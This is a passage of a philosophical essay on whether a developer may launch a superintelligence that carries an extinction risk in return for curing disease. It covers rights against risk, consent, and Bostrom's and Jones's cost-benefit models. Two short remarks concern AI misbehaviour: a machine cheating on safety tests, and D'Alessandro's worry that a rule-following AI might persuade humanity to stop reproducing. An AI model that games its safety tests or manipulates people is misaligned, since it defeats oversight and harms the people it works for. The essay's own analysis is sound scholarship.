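Nozick also thought that people can be owed compensation for being stopped from imposing a risk. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that, in his view, a community may stop people from privately enforcing their own rights, because private enforcement puts everyone around them at great risk, but must compensate the people it stops. By the same reasoning, a government that forbids a launch might owe the developer compensation. The government could pay that debt, but it could not compensate the people who would die while it delayed the cures.

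The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right against risk that others may sometimes override. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, one person may drive near another because the other may drive near him. Since not everyone takes the same risks, the system has to allow exchanges between different kinds of risk and benefit.

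Hansson's rule falls between two simpler principles that *Risk Ethics* describes. The collectivist principle allows a risk to one person in return for a large enough benefit to anyone else, which leaves individuals with little protection. The individualist principle allows a risk only if the person exposed to it benefits, so a few people who gain nothing could block a project that helps everyone else.

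Hansson's rule cannot rely on an exchange of similar risks in the case of the launch, because hardly anyone else can put the developer's staff in comparable danger. The people exposed to the risk would have to receive benefits in exchange. The man of 90 probably gains from a launch now and the healthy child probably loses, though she might still gain from either launch compared with no launch ever. We therefore cannot tell whether the launch satisfies Hansson's rule until someone works out what each person gains and loses, and checks whether the cures would reach the people who bore the risk.

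Steigleder doubts that such exchanges of risk can justify even driving, since some pedestrians never drive and it is hard to tell whether all the other risks balance out. He asks instead whether the risk can be controlled. A careful driver can normally control the danger to a pedestrian, so banning her from driving would restrict her freedom too much. But Steigleder presumes that it is wrong to impose risks that nobody can control, and risks that would harm a great many people at once, unless there is a special justification such as the consent of everyone affected. A launch with a 10% or even a 2% chance of killing everyone would be forbidden on both grounds.

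Maheshwari and Nyholm would add a condition to Hansson's rule, that the system must not involve domination. This is sensible, because a slave whose master invests wisely on his behalf may benefit from the arrangement and still have a complaint.

### Reduce the risk to one in a million

If the risk of extinction is 10%, most of these views count against launching now. They disagree if the developer somehow reduces the risk to one in a million. A risk that small shortens the life expectancy of someone with forty years left by about 21 minutes. Across 8 billion people, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur from ordinary causes in 68 minutes.

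With a threshold of 1 in 500,000, the launch now infringes nobody's rights. On McCarthy's view, it still infringes the rights of 8 billion people, but the prospect of ending most ordinary death is about as strong a justification as anyone could have. Hansson's rule probably permits the launch too if everyone shares in the cures, since even a healthy child stands to gain much more than 21 minutes. Maheshwari and Nyholm's objection still applies because the developer still decides alone.

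A particle collider with the same one-in-a-million risk would also pass the threshold, but it would be harder to defend. New knowledge of physics would have to justify 8,000 expected deaths, and most of the people at risk would benefit only slightly.

Smith proposes measuring a risk instead by how much explanation the harm would need if it happened. If one of the 100,000 revolvers killed B, nobody would ask how such a thing was possible, because one of them had to be loaded. If making toast killed the neighbour, people would look for faulty wiring, a gas leak or a reason nobody raised the alarm. On this "normic" measure, the revolvers are a high risk however many there are, and making toast is a low one.

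The result for AI depends on the source of the one-in-a-million risk. If training gives a machine one of a million possible sets of goals, more or less by luck, and one of those sets is lethal, launching it would resemble the revolvers, and Smith's right would forbid it. Launching it would instead resemble the toaster if the machine could kill everyone only after several well-tested safeguards failed in ways that called for an investigation. This seems to capture a real difference between gambling with people's lives and running a carefully managed hazard.

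But a large danger can also count as small on the normic measure. Smith considers a version of the river case in which fences and trespassing laws keep people away from the water. Any injury would then need a special explanation, so tipping in the chemical infringes nobody's rights, even if the chance of injury is still 63%. Similarly, a developer could add safeguards until a disaster would be very surprising, even though its probability given the evidence was still 10%. As Smith notes, we can also recognise a right against high probabilities of harm. We would certainly need such a right for extinction.

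All these theories also have trouble distinguishing a risk that everyone will die together from separate risks to each person. Imagine a pollutant that gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. It would almost certainly kill thousands of people, but humanity would survive. A launch with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would almost certainly kill nobody, but if it went wrong it would kill everyone. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so a right that belongs to individuals is equally strong in both. If the launch is worse because it could end humanity, something other than each person's right to life must explain why.

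### Whether rights give way when the stakes are high

Nozick treated rights as nearly absolute. He thought it wrong to violate one person's rights even to prevent a larger number of violations. Yet according to Smith, he allowed that violating rights might be permissible to avert "catastrophic moral horror". A developer might say that 620 million deaths over ten years meet that description.

Rights may well give way when the stakes are high enough, but this exception is for averting a catastrophe, and a launch with a 10% chance of extinction would avert one catastrophe by risking a bigger one. A government would have a stronger claim to the exception. Even if seizing a developer's computers infringes its property rights, preventing a 10% chance of extinction is a good enough reason to do it. The stakes are high on both sides, so high stakes alone don't settle whose rights should give way.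 If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the developer's appeal to catastrophe would be much stronger, because it would be weighing 8,000 expected deaths against the 620 million the launch could prevent.

Some philosophers hold that a few rights can never be overridden. Alan Gewirth argues that one of these is the right of innocent people not to be the intended victims of a homicidal project. That right doesn't help much here, because the developer doesn't intend anyone's death.

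Steigleder considers whether someone may put bystanders in danger of death to save another person, given that killing a bystander outright for that purpose would be wrong. His example is a parent racing a badly injured child to hospital. He is inclined to allow speeding only as far as the parent can control the extra danger to others. He grants that in theory a very good chance of saving people might justify a smaller risk of severe harm to others, but only in an emergency and not as a standing practice. The launch doesn't meet this condition because it imposes a larger risk than it removes. The average person has about a 7.8% risk of dying from ordinary causes over ten years, and the developer would remove that risk by imposing one of 10%.

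### Killing and letting die

The totals in the example, 800 million and 768 million expected deaths, count both deaths the developer would cause and deaths it would fail to prevent. If it launches now, it causes all the expected deaths, but if it waits, it causes only 148 million. On the usual view that killing is worse than letting die, waiting is therefore much better, even though the totals are close.

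Waiting is the better choice if causing a death is just 7% worse than failing to prevent one, even with the 1% background risk of another catastrophe, which raised the total for waiting to about 840 million. If the moral difference is large enough, never launching becomes the best choice, because a developer that never launches kills nobody.

It is less clear that a government can rely on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. A developer that holds back resembles a swimmer who decides not to attempt a rescue. A government that forbids a willing developer to launch resembles someone who holds the swimmer back, and people who block a rescue cannot always say that they merely let the victim die. But holding the swimmer back is much easier to defend if the rescue has a one-in-ten chance of drowning everyone on the beach.

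The stronger objection is that the distinction matters most when the people an act might kill are different from the people it might save. A surgeon may not kill one patient to provide organs for five others. But she may perform an operation that could kill a patient who would otherwise die, and it would be odd for her to refuse because she would have caused his death if the operation killed him. The launch resembles both cases. It offers nearly everyone a benefit along with the danger, but it would help the old partly to the detriment of the young, who could more safely wait. Also, a surgeon normally operates only after the patient has agreed.

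## Ask whether those exposed have consented or could

If everyone exposed to the launch had agreed to it, as a patient agrees to a risky operation, most objections based on rights would disappear. So it matters whether a developer could get people's agreement or find a substitute for it.

Informed consent became the dominant doctrine in medicine only during the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. It replaced an ethos in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. For research, the Nuremberg Code, written in response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments, states that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential". Valid consent requires the doctor to tell the patient what the treatment involves, what might go wrong and what the alternatives are. The patient has to understand this and be free to refuse.

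The uncertainty of the developer's estimate need not rule out consent, since patients can validly join a trial of an untested drug if the researchers admit how little they know. Understanding is harder to secure among 8 billion people, many of whom have never heard of superintelligence, and the freedom to refuse is harder still. A surgeon can simply not operate on a patient who refuses, but if one person refuses the launch, the developer must either expose her anyway or cancel it for everyone.

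### Eight billion vetoes

*Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) describes proposals to use informed consent, which began as a protection for patients' autonomy, to legitimise technological risks. Sven Ove Hansson argued in the same year that informed consent does not work for technological risks. It gives each person a veto, and if everyone affected by a bridge or a factory could veto it, hardly anyone would build anything. A weaker rule would not be informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (Hansson, quoted in Häggström).

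If each of 8 billion people could veto a risk, somebody would be practically certain to do so. Even if everyone decided independently and each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 3,000.

One could limit the veto to projects that might end humanity, which would spare bridges and factories. This is more defensible, but it would still give each person the power to block a launch whose risk was one in a million, and the people whom the cures would have saved would die as a result.

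Hansson also objects that informed consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they ought to help shape the alternatives. Suppose the developer asks a healthy woman of 40 to choose between launching now and never launching. She might well choose to launch now. But if the choice were between launching now at a 10% risk and launching in ten years at a 2% risk, she might choose to wait. The developer could not treat her first answer as consent if it had not offered her the option of waiting.

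### The precedent of climate engineering

Climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, is the nearest case that philosophers have examined in detail. One proposal is to inject sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This would affect the whole world, and nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines for the field, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent.

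Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, doubts that anyone could obtain informed consent for a global geoengineering scheme. Some of the people affected do not exist yet, the science is too uncertain to give the rest reliable information, and consent is hardly voluntary when people cannot opt out. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a guideline in 2009, but by 2013 they had rejected the medical model of consent and called instead for decisions by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

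Wong suspects that people who insist on everyone's explicit consent assume one ideal of democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if those subject to it took part in making it. Someone who prefers representative democracy might require only that people would accept the institutions that decide. That is a fair answer to a citizen who complains that nobody asked her personally about a tax, but it does little to justify the risks an AI company imposes, because nobody elected the company.

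Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that solar geoengineering does not always require consent. Most people would accept acting without consent in an emergency that left no time to ask. A developer might say that 170,000 deaths a day are such an emergency. But suppose it spends a year informing people and collecting their answers, while research lowers the risk from 10% to 9.2%, the average pace in the example. About 62 million people die during the year, bringing total expected deaths to 792 million, slightly fewer than the 800 million from launching at once. If the research achieved nothing, the delay would add about 56 million expected deaths. So the case for overriding consent depends on whether the developer would learn anything useful about safety during that year.

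### Silence, chatbots and parents

A developer that has not asked people to consent to catastrophic risk cannot assume that they have consented tacitly, through what they do or fail to do. Someone who gets into a taxi accepts the ordinary risks of traffic, but not the risk that the driver will try to jump a rising bridge. Similarly, if a billion people use the developer's chatbot, they have accepted only the ordinary risks of using a chatbot. The other 7 billion people have not accepted even those.

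Wong describes a more careful version, which he calls implied consent. An analyst finds a technology that people already accept and infers that they would accept another with a similar level of risk. This assumes that the analyst can measure both risks on one objective scale, that people's values carry over from the market to the rest of life, and that these values stay the same over time. It also lets experts decide for everyone while claiming only to report what everyone wants.

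Even if an analyst could solve these problems, the launch would fail the test. The yearly risk of death from driving is very roughly 1 in 10,000, while the risk from launching now is about 1 in 10, a thousand times larger. Outside war and a few extreme sports, people rarely accept a risk that high unless they are already in mortal danger.

Failure to protest is even weaker evidence of consent. At a meeting, silence can mean assent if the chair explains the proposal, asks for objections and would act on them. Silence about the launch would count only if the developer could show that people knew about the 10% risk, knew that the developer would treat silence as a yes, and could have prevented or escaped the launch by speaking up. In the eighteenth century, David Hume made a similar argument against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared it to saying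 that a man consents to the captain's rule by remaining on a ship, although someone carried him aboard asleep and he can leave only by jumping into the sea. People who object to the launch have no way to escape at all.

Roughly a quarter of the people exposed are under 15, and parents normally decide for them. But parents are supposed to use this authority for the child's sake, so a parent consenting to the launch would have to show that it is good for that child. The mother of a girl with an incurable cancer could perhaps show this, but the parents of a healthy girl could not, because launching now gives their daughter a 10% chance of death and waiting gives her little more than 2%. Those parents might also be poor judges if they are ill enough to need the cures themselves. And the mother of the girl with cancer can consent only for her own daughter, while the launch exposes everyone else's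 children too.

### What people would agree to

The developer's last resort is hypothetical consent, meaning the agreement people would give under stated conditions. Doctors seem to rely on it when they give blood to an unconscious patient who would surely have agreed. But Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, acknowledges that the idea is puzzling. Water that would have been available under other conditions doesn't help a thirsty man, and it is hard to see why consent that someone would have given should work any better. Hypothetical consent may also be redundant. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and that wish seems by itself to be reason enough for the transfusion.

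Enoch answers the second worry by comparing two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from a transfusion, one of whom is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it. Treating her is at least more problematic, so what she would have said seems to matter in addition to what would do her good. Yet a man with a terror of needles would also have refused if awake, and Enoch thinks doctors may treat him while he is unconscious. The man sees his terror as a nuisance he would like to be rid of, whereas the woman's faith is part of who she is. The test is therefore whether the treatment fits the commitments a person identifies with.

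To use this argument, the developer would have to show that launching now fits the deep commitments of the people it puts at risk. Häggström doubts that it does, and guesses that an average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. A developer could reply that some people's fear of AI is a phobia, like the fear of needles. But a father who would rather die at 80 than expose his children to a one-in-ten risk of death is acting on what he cares about most.

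Another problem with hypothetical consent is that it can serve only one of the two reasons Enoch gives for respecting autonomy. It can help avoid alienating people from their own deepest commitments. But where the reason is sovereignty, or having the last word on matters that are one's own to decide, hypothetical consent is "no consent at all". In Enoch's example, his daughter won't pass him the salt because she is concerned for his health. Her refusal doesn't threaten his deep commitments, but the decision is his, and what he would have chosen in some other state of mind makes no difference.

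Enoch thinks that in politics we care both about having the final say over our own lives and about living by our deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent therefore works best for people who cannot answer, such as a patient in a coma, and badly for people who can. The developer could ask most of the 8 billion people exposed to the risk.

### Rescue or gold

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed a stricter test in a 1999 paper on the ethics of creating children. In her example, a wealthy man wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off and whom he can't contact. He flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall, but he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk if asked.

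Shiffrin thinks that the pilot has wronged him, but that someone who breaks an unconscious man's arm while pulling him out of danger has done nothing wrong. She explains the difference by arguing that we may harm a person who cannot consent in order to spare him a greater harm, but not merely to give him a benefit, even a large one.

If this is right, much depends on whether ending disease and ageing would rescue people or only enrich them. For anyone who would otherwise die, "rescue" seems the better word, and Shiffrin herself counts death among the harms. One could argue that any years beyond the normal human span of about eighty would be a windfall, like the gold, but a doctor who cures an 85-year-old woman of pneumonia has saved her life.

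How many people launching now would rescue depends on the alternative. If nobody would otherwise ever build the technology, everyone now alive needs the cures. If the alternative is a launch in ten years, launching now would rescue only the 620 million people who would die in the meantime. The other 7.38 billion would get the cures anyway if the later launch went well. Apart from relief from illness during those ten years, they would gain only earlier access to whatever wealth and knowledge the machine brings, which is a benefit but doesn't rescue them from harm. By launching now, the developer adds 8 percentage points to their risk of death.

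Nobody knows for certain which group they belong to, but a healthy child can be fairly confident. A rescuer may break a man's arm to save his life, but may not risk his life to save his arm. For the child, the launch looks more like the second case. A man of 90 is in the opposite position, and Shiffrin's principle might allow a launch that affected only people like him, if they were unable to answer for themselves. In either case, a developer that accepted the principle could not defend the launch by citing economic growth or scientific discovery, because nobody needs rescuing from a lack of either.

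D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that such principles seem to condemn having children, which is an awkward result. Every child will suffer pain and eventually die, and no child can agree to this before she exists. Her parents also don't rescue her from anything by conceiving her, and a couple who stay childless wrong nobody. Several philosophers have concluded that having children is wrong, though Shiffrin herself concluded only that it is morally more hazardous than people suppose.

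D'Alessandro worries that an AI system built to follow such rules might try to persuade humanity to stop reproducing and die out. It would be strange to forbid the launch because it risks extinction, on the basis of a principle that implies, if followed consistently, that humanity should go extinct.

The principle needs a limit, and a plausible one is to require consent only from people who already exist. It would then no longer condemn parents, because before a child is conceived there is nobody whose refusal they could ignore. It would still count against a developer that launches without asking, because billions of people exist and have views. Another principle would be needed to explain why it is wrong to conceive a child who is sure to have a miserable life.

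### Nobody agreed to wait, either

A defender of the launch can reply that if exposing people to death without their consent is wrong, stopping AI seems wrong too. Nobody has asked the man of 90 whether he is willing to die while researchers make the technology safer. In a passage Häggström quotes, Bostrom answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

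If killing differs morally from letting die, a developer that chooses to stop work on a machine doesn't need permission from the people the machine might have saved, though they may still think it should have helped them. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, but not to refrain from operating.

A government that forbids the launch needs to justify doing so, since it is stopping a willing rescuer. If it stopped a dying man from taking an untested drug, he could fairly protest that he was the only person at risk, but not if the drug had a one-in-ten chance of starting an epidemic that killed everyone.

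In one of Enoch's cases, a stranger is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable, and there is no common language in which to warn her. Holding her back until an interpreter arrives seems permissible, since she would surely agree if she knew. But if she still wants to cross after hearing the warning, what she would have said no longer matters. The case suggests that a government could appeal to hypothetical consent to justify a pause while people learn about the risk and say what they want, but not a permanent ban after they have understood the risk and chosen to take it.

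A pause also lets people change their answer next year, whereas a launch that goes wrong permanently ends the discussion. But the delay is equally irreversible for the 170,000 people who die on each day of the pause.

The moral difference between launching and holding back shrinks as the risk falls. D'Alessandro cites Charlotte Unruh's principle that when an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. The principle does not cover launching now at a 10% risk, because that raises the healthy child's risk. It probably would cover a launch with a one-in-a-million risk, since even a healthy child is more likely than that to die of ordinary causes within ten years. A developer with such a machine could reasonably say that holding it back needs as much justification as launching it.

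The same symmetry is a problem for the universal veto. Someone would object to launching and someone would object to waiting, so a rule that requires unanimous agreement to each option would forbid both, even though one of them has to happen. The veto can settle the choice only if we have already decided that waiting is the default.

### A solid majority

Häggström admits that requiring the consent of literally everyone on Earth would amount to a blanket prohibition, which is "a bit much" even for him. But he thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes what he calls the most momentous action in human history. In his earlier paper, he wanted elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and a well-informed electorate, and said that we had neither. He would want this even if the launch were certain to be safe, because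 it would still disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

Even if two-thirds of the 8 billion people agreed to the launch, it would expose the other 2.7 billion or so without their consent. Wong mentions group consent, which the philosopher Jukka Varelius and others have discussed, as a possible addition to the usual models of consent, but notes that what would justify it remains controversial. If two of the three passengers had told the taxi driver to jump the bridge, the third would still not have agreed. Whether their votes could commit her depends on the authority of the voting procedure, and it isn't obvious that the family has adopted one.

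Even so, Häggström's demand rules out a launch on the developer's judgment alone, and it would require the developer to explain the gamble to the people who would bear it. The demand could also be used against his own side. If a solid majority of humanity understood the 10% risk and wanted to launch now, the governments that kept blocking the launch would have to explain to the man of 90 why his agreement, and that of most other people, was not enough.

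## Calculate what each living person stands to gain and lose

Whether the man of 90 and the healthy child have reason to agree to a launch depends largely on what it would do for them. Bostrom calculates this for people now alive. He begins by comparing humanity's choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a risk of death that rises slightly every day. The operation might kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. Bostrom rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because someone who survives a round is only back where he started. Whether and when the patient should have surgery depends on such things as how good his life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

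### The 97% result

Bostrom's first model offers only two choices, launching immediately or never launching. He gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

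(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 1,400 years do most of the work. If success added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to cure, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. Better lives raise the limit again. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the two limits would be 98.6% and two thirds. The general condition is

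x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case.

These limits are averages, and individual limits vary with age. Suppose again that success adds only 20 years. A child with 75 years left gains from a launch only if the risk is below 21%, while a 90-year-old man with four years left gains at any risk below 83%. A 10% risk is below both limits, so by this measure launching now is better than never launching for almost everyone alive, even if the cures are modest. Whether people should wait for a safer launch is a harder question.

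### How long to wait

In Bostrom's second model, research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting a little longer pays as long as the risk is falling faster than people are dying. More exactly, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is more than nine years. Very fast progress makes for short waits because the work is soon finished. With no progress at all there is nothing to wait for, and an immediate launch gives a higher life expectancy even at a risk of 95%.

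These waits are probably too short because Bostrom gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying from ordinary causes each year. That gets the average remaining lifespan right but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Among 8 billion people, it would mean 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a delay of a few years than his model implies.

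The choice of death rate makes a large difference in the running example. If the risk falls smoothly from 10% to 2% over ten years, research removes about 15% of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's death rate, the developer should launch as soon as the risk is below 13%, which means launching now. With the actual death rate, it should wait until the risk is between 4% and 5%, which takes about five years. Launching then would mean about 654 million expected deaths, well below the totals for launching now or waiting ten years. In one version of his paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In another he calls it "plausible", which is the safer claim.

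Bostrom also tries other assumptions. Some people care less about a benefit the further away it is. Discounting future years at 3% annually shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, and 40 years to about 18, which lowers the limit in the simple model from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%. If people are reluctant to gamble with the years they already expect, the best waits are somewhat longer.

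His more elaborate models separate the years before anyone has a working superintelligence from the period between its creation and its release. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the machine itself, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. In one version, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% or less after that, so nearly half the risk is gone within 16 months. For a machine that starts with a 20% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is a little over 10%. A machine that starts at 1% should be launched at once. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of these scenarios, it is even best to speed up development of the capability so that the productive phase of safety work starts earlier.

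The short pauses depend less than the earlier results on how many people die in the meantime. When Bostrom cut ordinary mortality almost to nothing, the best pause for a machine with a 20% initial risk was still 1.3 years, though for one with a 50% initial risk it rose from 1.3 years to 6.3. The short pauses depend much more on the assumption that safety work reduces the risk quickly once the machine exists, which is reasonable but is a guess about research that nobody has done yet.

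Bostrom then adds safety tests. The developer doesn't know whether its machine started with a risk of 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and it runs a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment, so a machine with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. The developer can use these tests to identify a very dangerous machine, but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. It can still launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom assumes the machine cannot cheat on the tests and the developer will act on the results.

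Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. He told critics that he would not defend this restriction as the correct view, only as one component of a more plausible one. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because a real pause could push the work into secret military projects, for instance, or become a permanent ban. Häggström calls the disclaimer about existing people a "deniability clause" and argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chose to publish first. Philosophers normally work out one component of a view at a time, and it would be odd to forbid that here. But Bostrom's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without any such qualification, which makes readers more likely to misread him in the way Häggström fears.

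### Who gains from launching now

In the running example, launching now gives everyone a 90% chance of living to see the cures. If the developer waits, a person has to survive ten more years and then a launch with a 2% risk, so her chance of seeing the cures is 0.98 times her chance of surviving the ten years. The two options are equally good for someone whose chance of surviving the ten years is 0.90/0.98, or about 91.8%. Anyone whose risk of dying within ten years is above about 8.2% does better if the developer launches now, and everyone else does better if it waits. The ten-year risks in this table are rough illustrations.

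| | Risk of dying within ten years | Chance of reaching the cures if the developer launches now | Chance if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy child | 0.3% | 90% | 97.7% |
| Person of 40 | 3% | 90% | 95.1% |
| Person at the threshold | 8.2% | 90% | 90% |
| Person of 70 | 30% | 90% | 68.6% |
| Man of 90 | 95% | 90% | 4.9% |

At current death rates, the worldwide average risk of dying within ten years passes 8.2% in the early fifties. The age is around 60 in a long-lived country such as Japan, and in the forties in the poorest countries. Roughly three-quarters of humanity is younger than the early fifties, so about that share would lose from launching now. Some young people would gain, including those with a serious illness and newborns in the few countries where about one child in ten dies before the age of five. Even if the threshold were 45, about 70% of humanity would be better off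 waiting.

So most people would lose a little from an immediate launch, and a minority would gain a lot. The child loses about 8 percentage points and the man of 90 gains 85, which is why the two options have nearly equal expected deaths.

The 1,400 years hardly affect the choice of when to launch, because a successful launch at either time leads to them. They do make never launching look terrible. If we also count the ten years people live through while waiting, the threshold rises only from 8.2% to about 8.9%.

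The two risk estimates matter much more. If ten years of research reduced the risk only to 5%, the threshold would fall to 5.3%, which the average person reaches in their mid-forties. If launching now carried a risk of 3% and waiting reduced it to 2%, the threshold would be about 1%. Most adults are above that, so they would do better if the developer launched at once.

If the cures took five years to arrive after a launch, the threshold age would drop by about five years. The threshold depends on a person's risk of dying during the ten years by which waiting delays the cures, and that period would begin when the person was five years older. But the 90-year-old man would gain much less, because he would probably die before the cures arrived.

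The surgery comparison therefore fits the man of 90 very well. The healthy child is more like a patient who will not need the operation for another sixty years. A surgeon proposes to operate on her today, with a 10% risk of killing her, although a much better surgeon will be available in ten years.

### What extra wealth is worth

Superintelligence might also make people rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year for as long as society runs it, and each year carries a 1% risk of human extinction. He estimates that the average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should switch the AI off once a year of life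 is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the risk.

The best time to stop the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption is equally good, which economists call log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would then be 55 times richer, and the total extinction risk would be one in three. But many economists think the value of extra consumption falls faster than this. They describe the speed with a number, γ, which is 1 for log utility. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility.

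Jones's second model is closer to the running example, because the whole risk comes at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for four kinds of success.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
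| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The figures for infinite consumption are surprisingly low because of how Jones measures its value. When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth makes a year of life only one-sixth better than the average American's year is now, and ordinary growth would provide part of that improvement anyway. Extra years of life don't diminish in value the way extra consumption does. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more, which by itself justifies a risk of up to 25%.

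If γ is 2 or more, a 10% risk is too high to accept for wealth alone, but acceptable in exchange for doubling the human lifespan. Bostrom also sees medicine as the main reason to take the gamble. Jones's total, unlike Bostrom's, includes people born later. It compares launching with never launching, as Bostrom's first model does, but Jones notes that it may be better to delay while the risk can still fall.

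His figures also fit rich countries better than poor ones. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) reports his suggestion that poorer countries might be more willing to take the gamble, because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to someone who has little. This is plausible, but the model can't be used to estimate how much more willing they would be. If γ is 2 and the average American consumes $40,000 a year, the equations imply that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death. Billions of people live on less than that and would certainly not consider their lives worse than death.

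Jones's first model assumes no growth once the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, instead assumed ordinary growth of 2% a year, which leaves less to gain from running the AI. In the case where this mattered most, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tested a six-month pause that would cut the AI's yearly extinction risk by 5% or 10% of its original level. The pause was worthwhile only if extra consumption kept its value fairly well and either people discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger cut. In the other cases, the loss from delaying growth outweighed the gain in safety.

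Spending money on reducing the risk can make waiting to launch more productive. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. In the paper's baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1%, spending could halve it, and the best policy is to devote 15.8% of GDP to this each year for a decade. Other assumptions give lower figures, but most of the paper's scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even for people who care nothing about future generations. In the running example, if extra spending brought the risk down to 2% in five years instead of ten, total expected deaths would fall from 768 million to about 464 million. A developer that claims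 the only alternative to launching now is a ten-year delay should have to explain why nobody can speed up the research.

### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom's simple model would also justify killing 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the rest. If 3% of people lived for another 1,400 years and everyone else died at once, the average remaining life would be 42 years, slightly more than the current 40 years. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his formula could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If the victims were chosen by lot, each person would face the same odds as in a launch with a 97% risk. Most people would find the lottery monstrous, even though it would leave 240 million survivors who could carry on human civilisation, while the launch would probably leave nobody.

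A defender of the launch can point out that the lottery deliberately kills people for the benefit of others, while a developer hopes that nobody will die. The lottery also produces winners and losers, and some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These differences may explain why the lottery is worse, but the life-expectancy calculation includes neither and gives both gambles the same score. A gamble that passes this test may therefore still be an atrocity. Lower risks don't avoid the problem, since at 10% the equivalent lottery would kill 800 million people. Jones acknowledges that his model treats the death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people instinctively fear extinction more.

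People also care about more than the length of their own lives. A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because some grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and some young people would hurry for their parents' sake.

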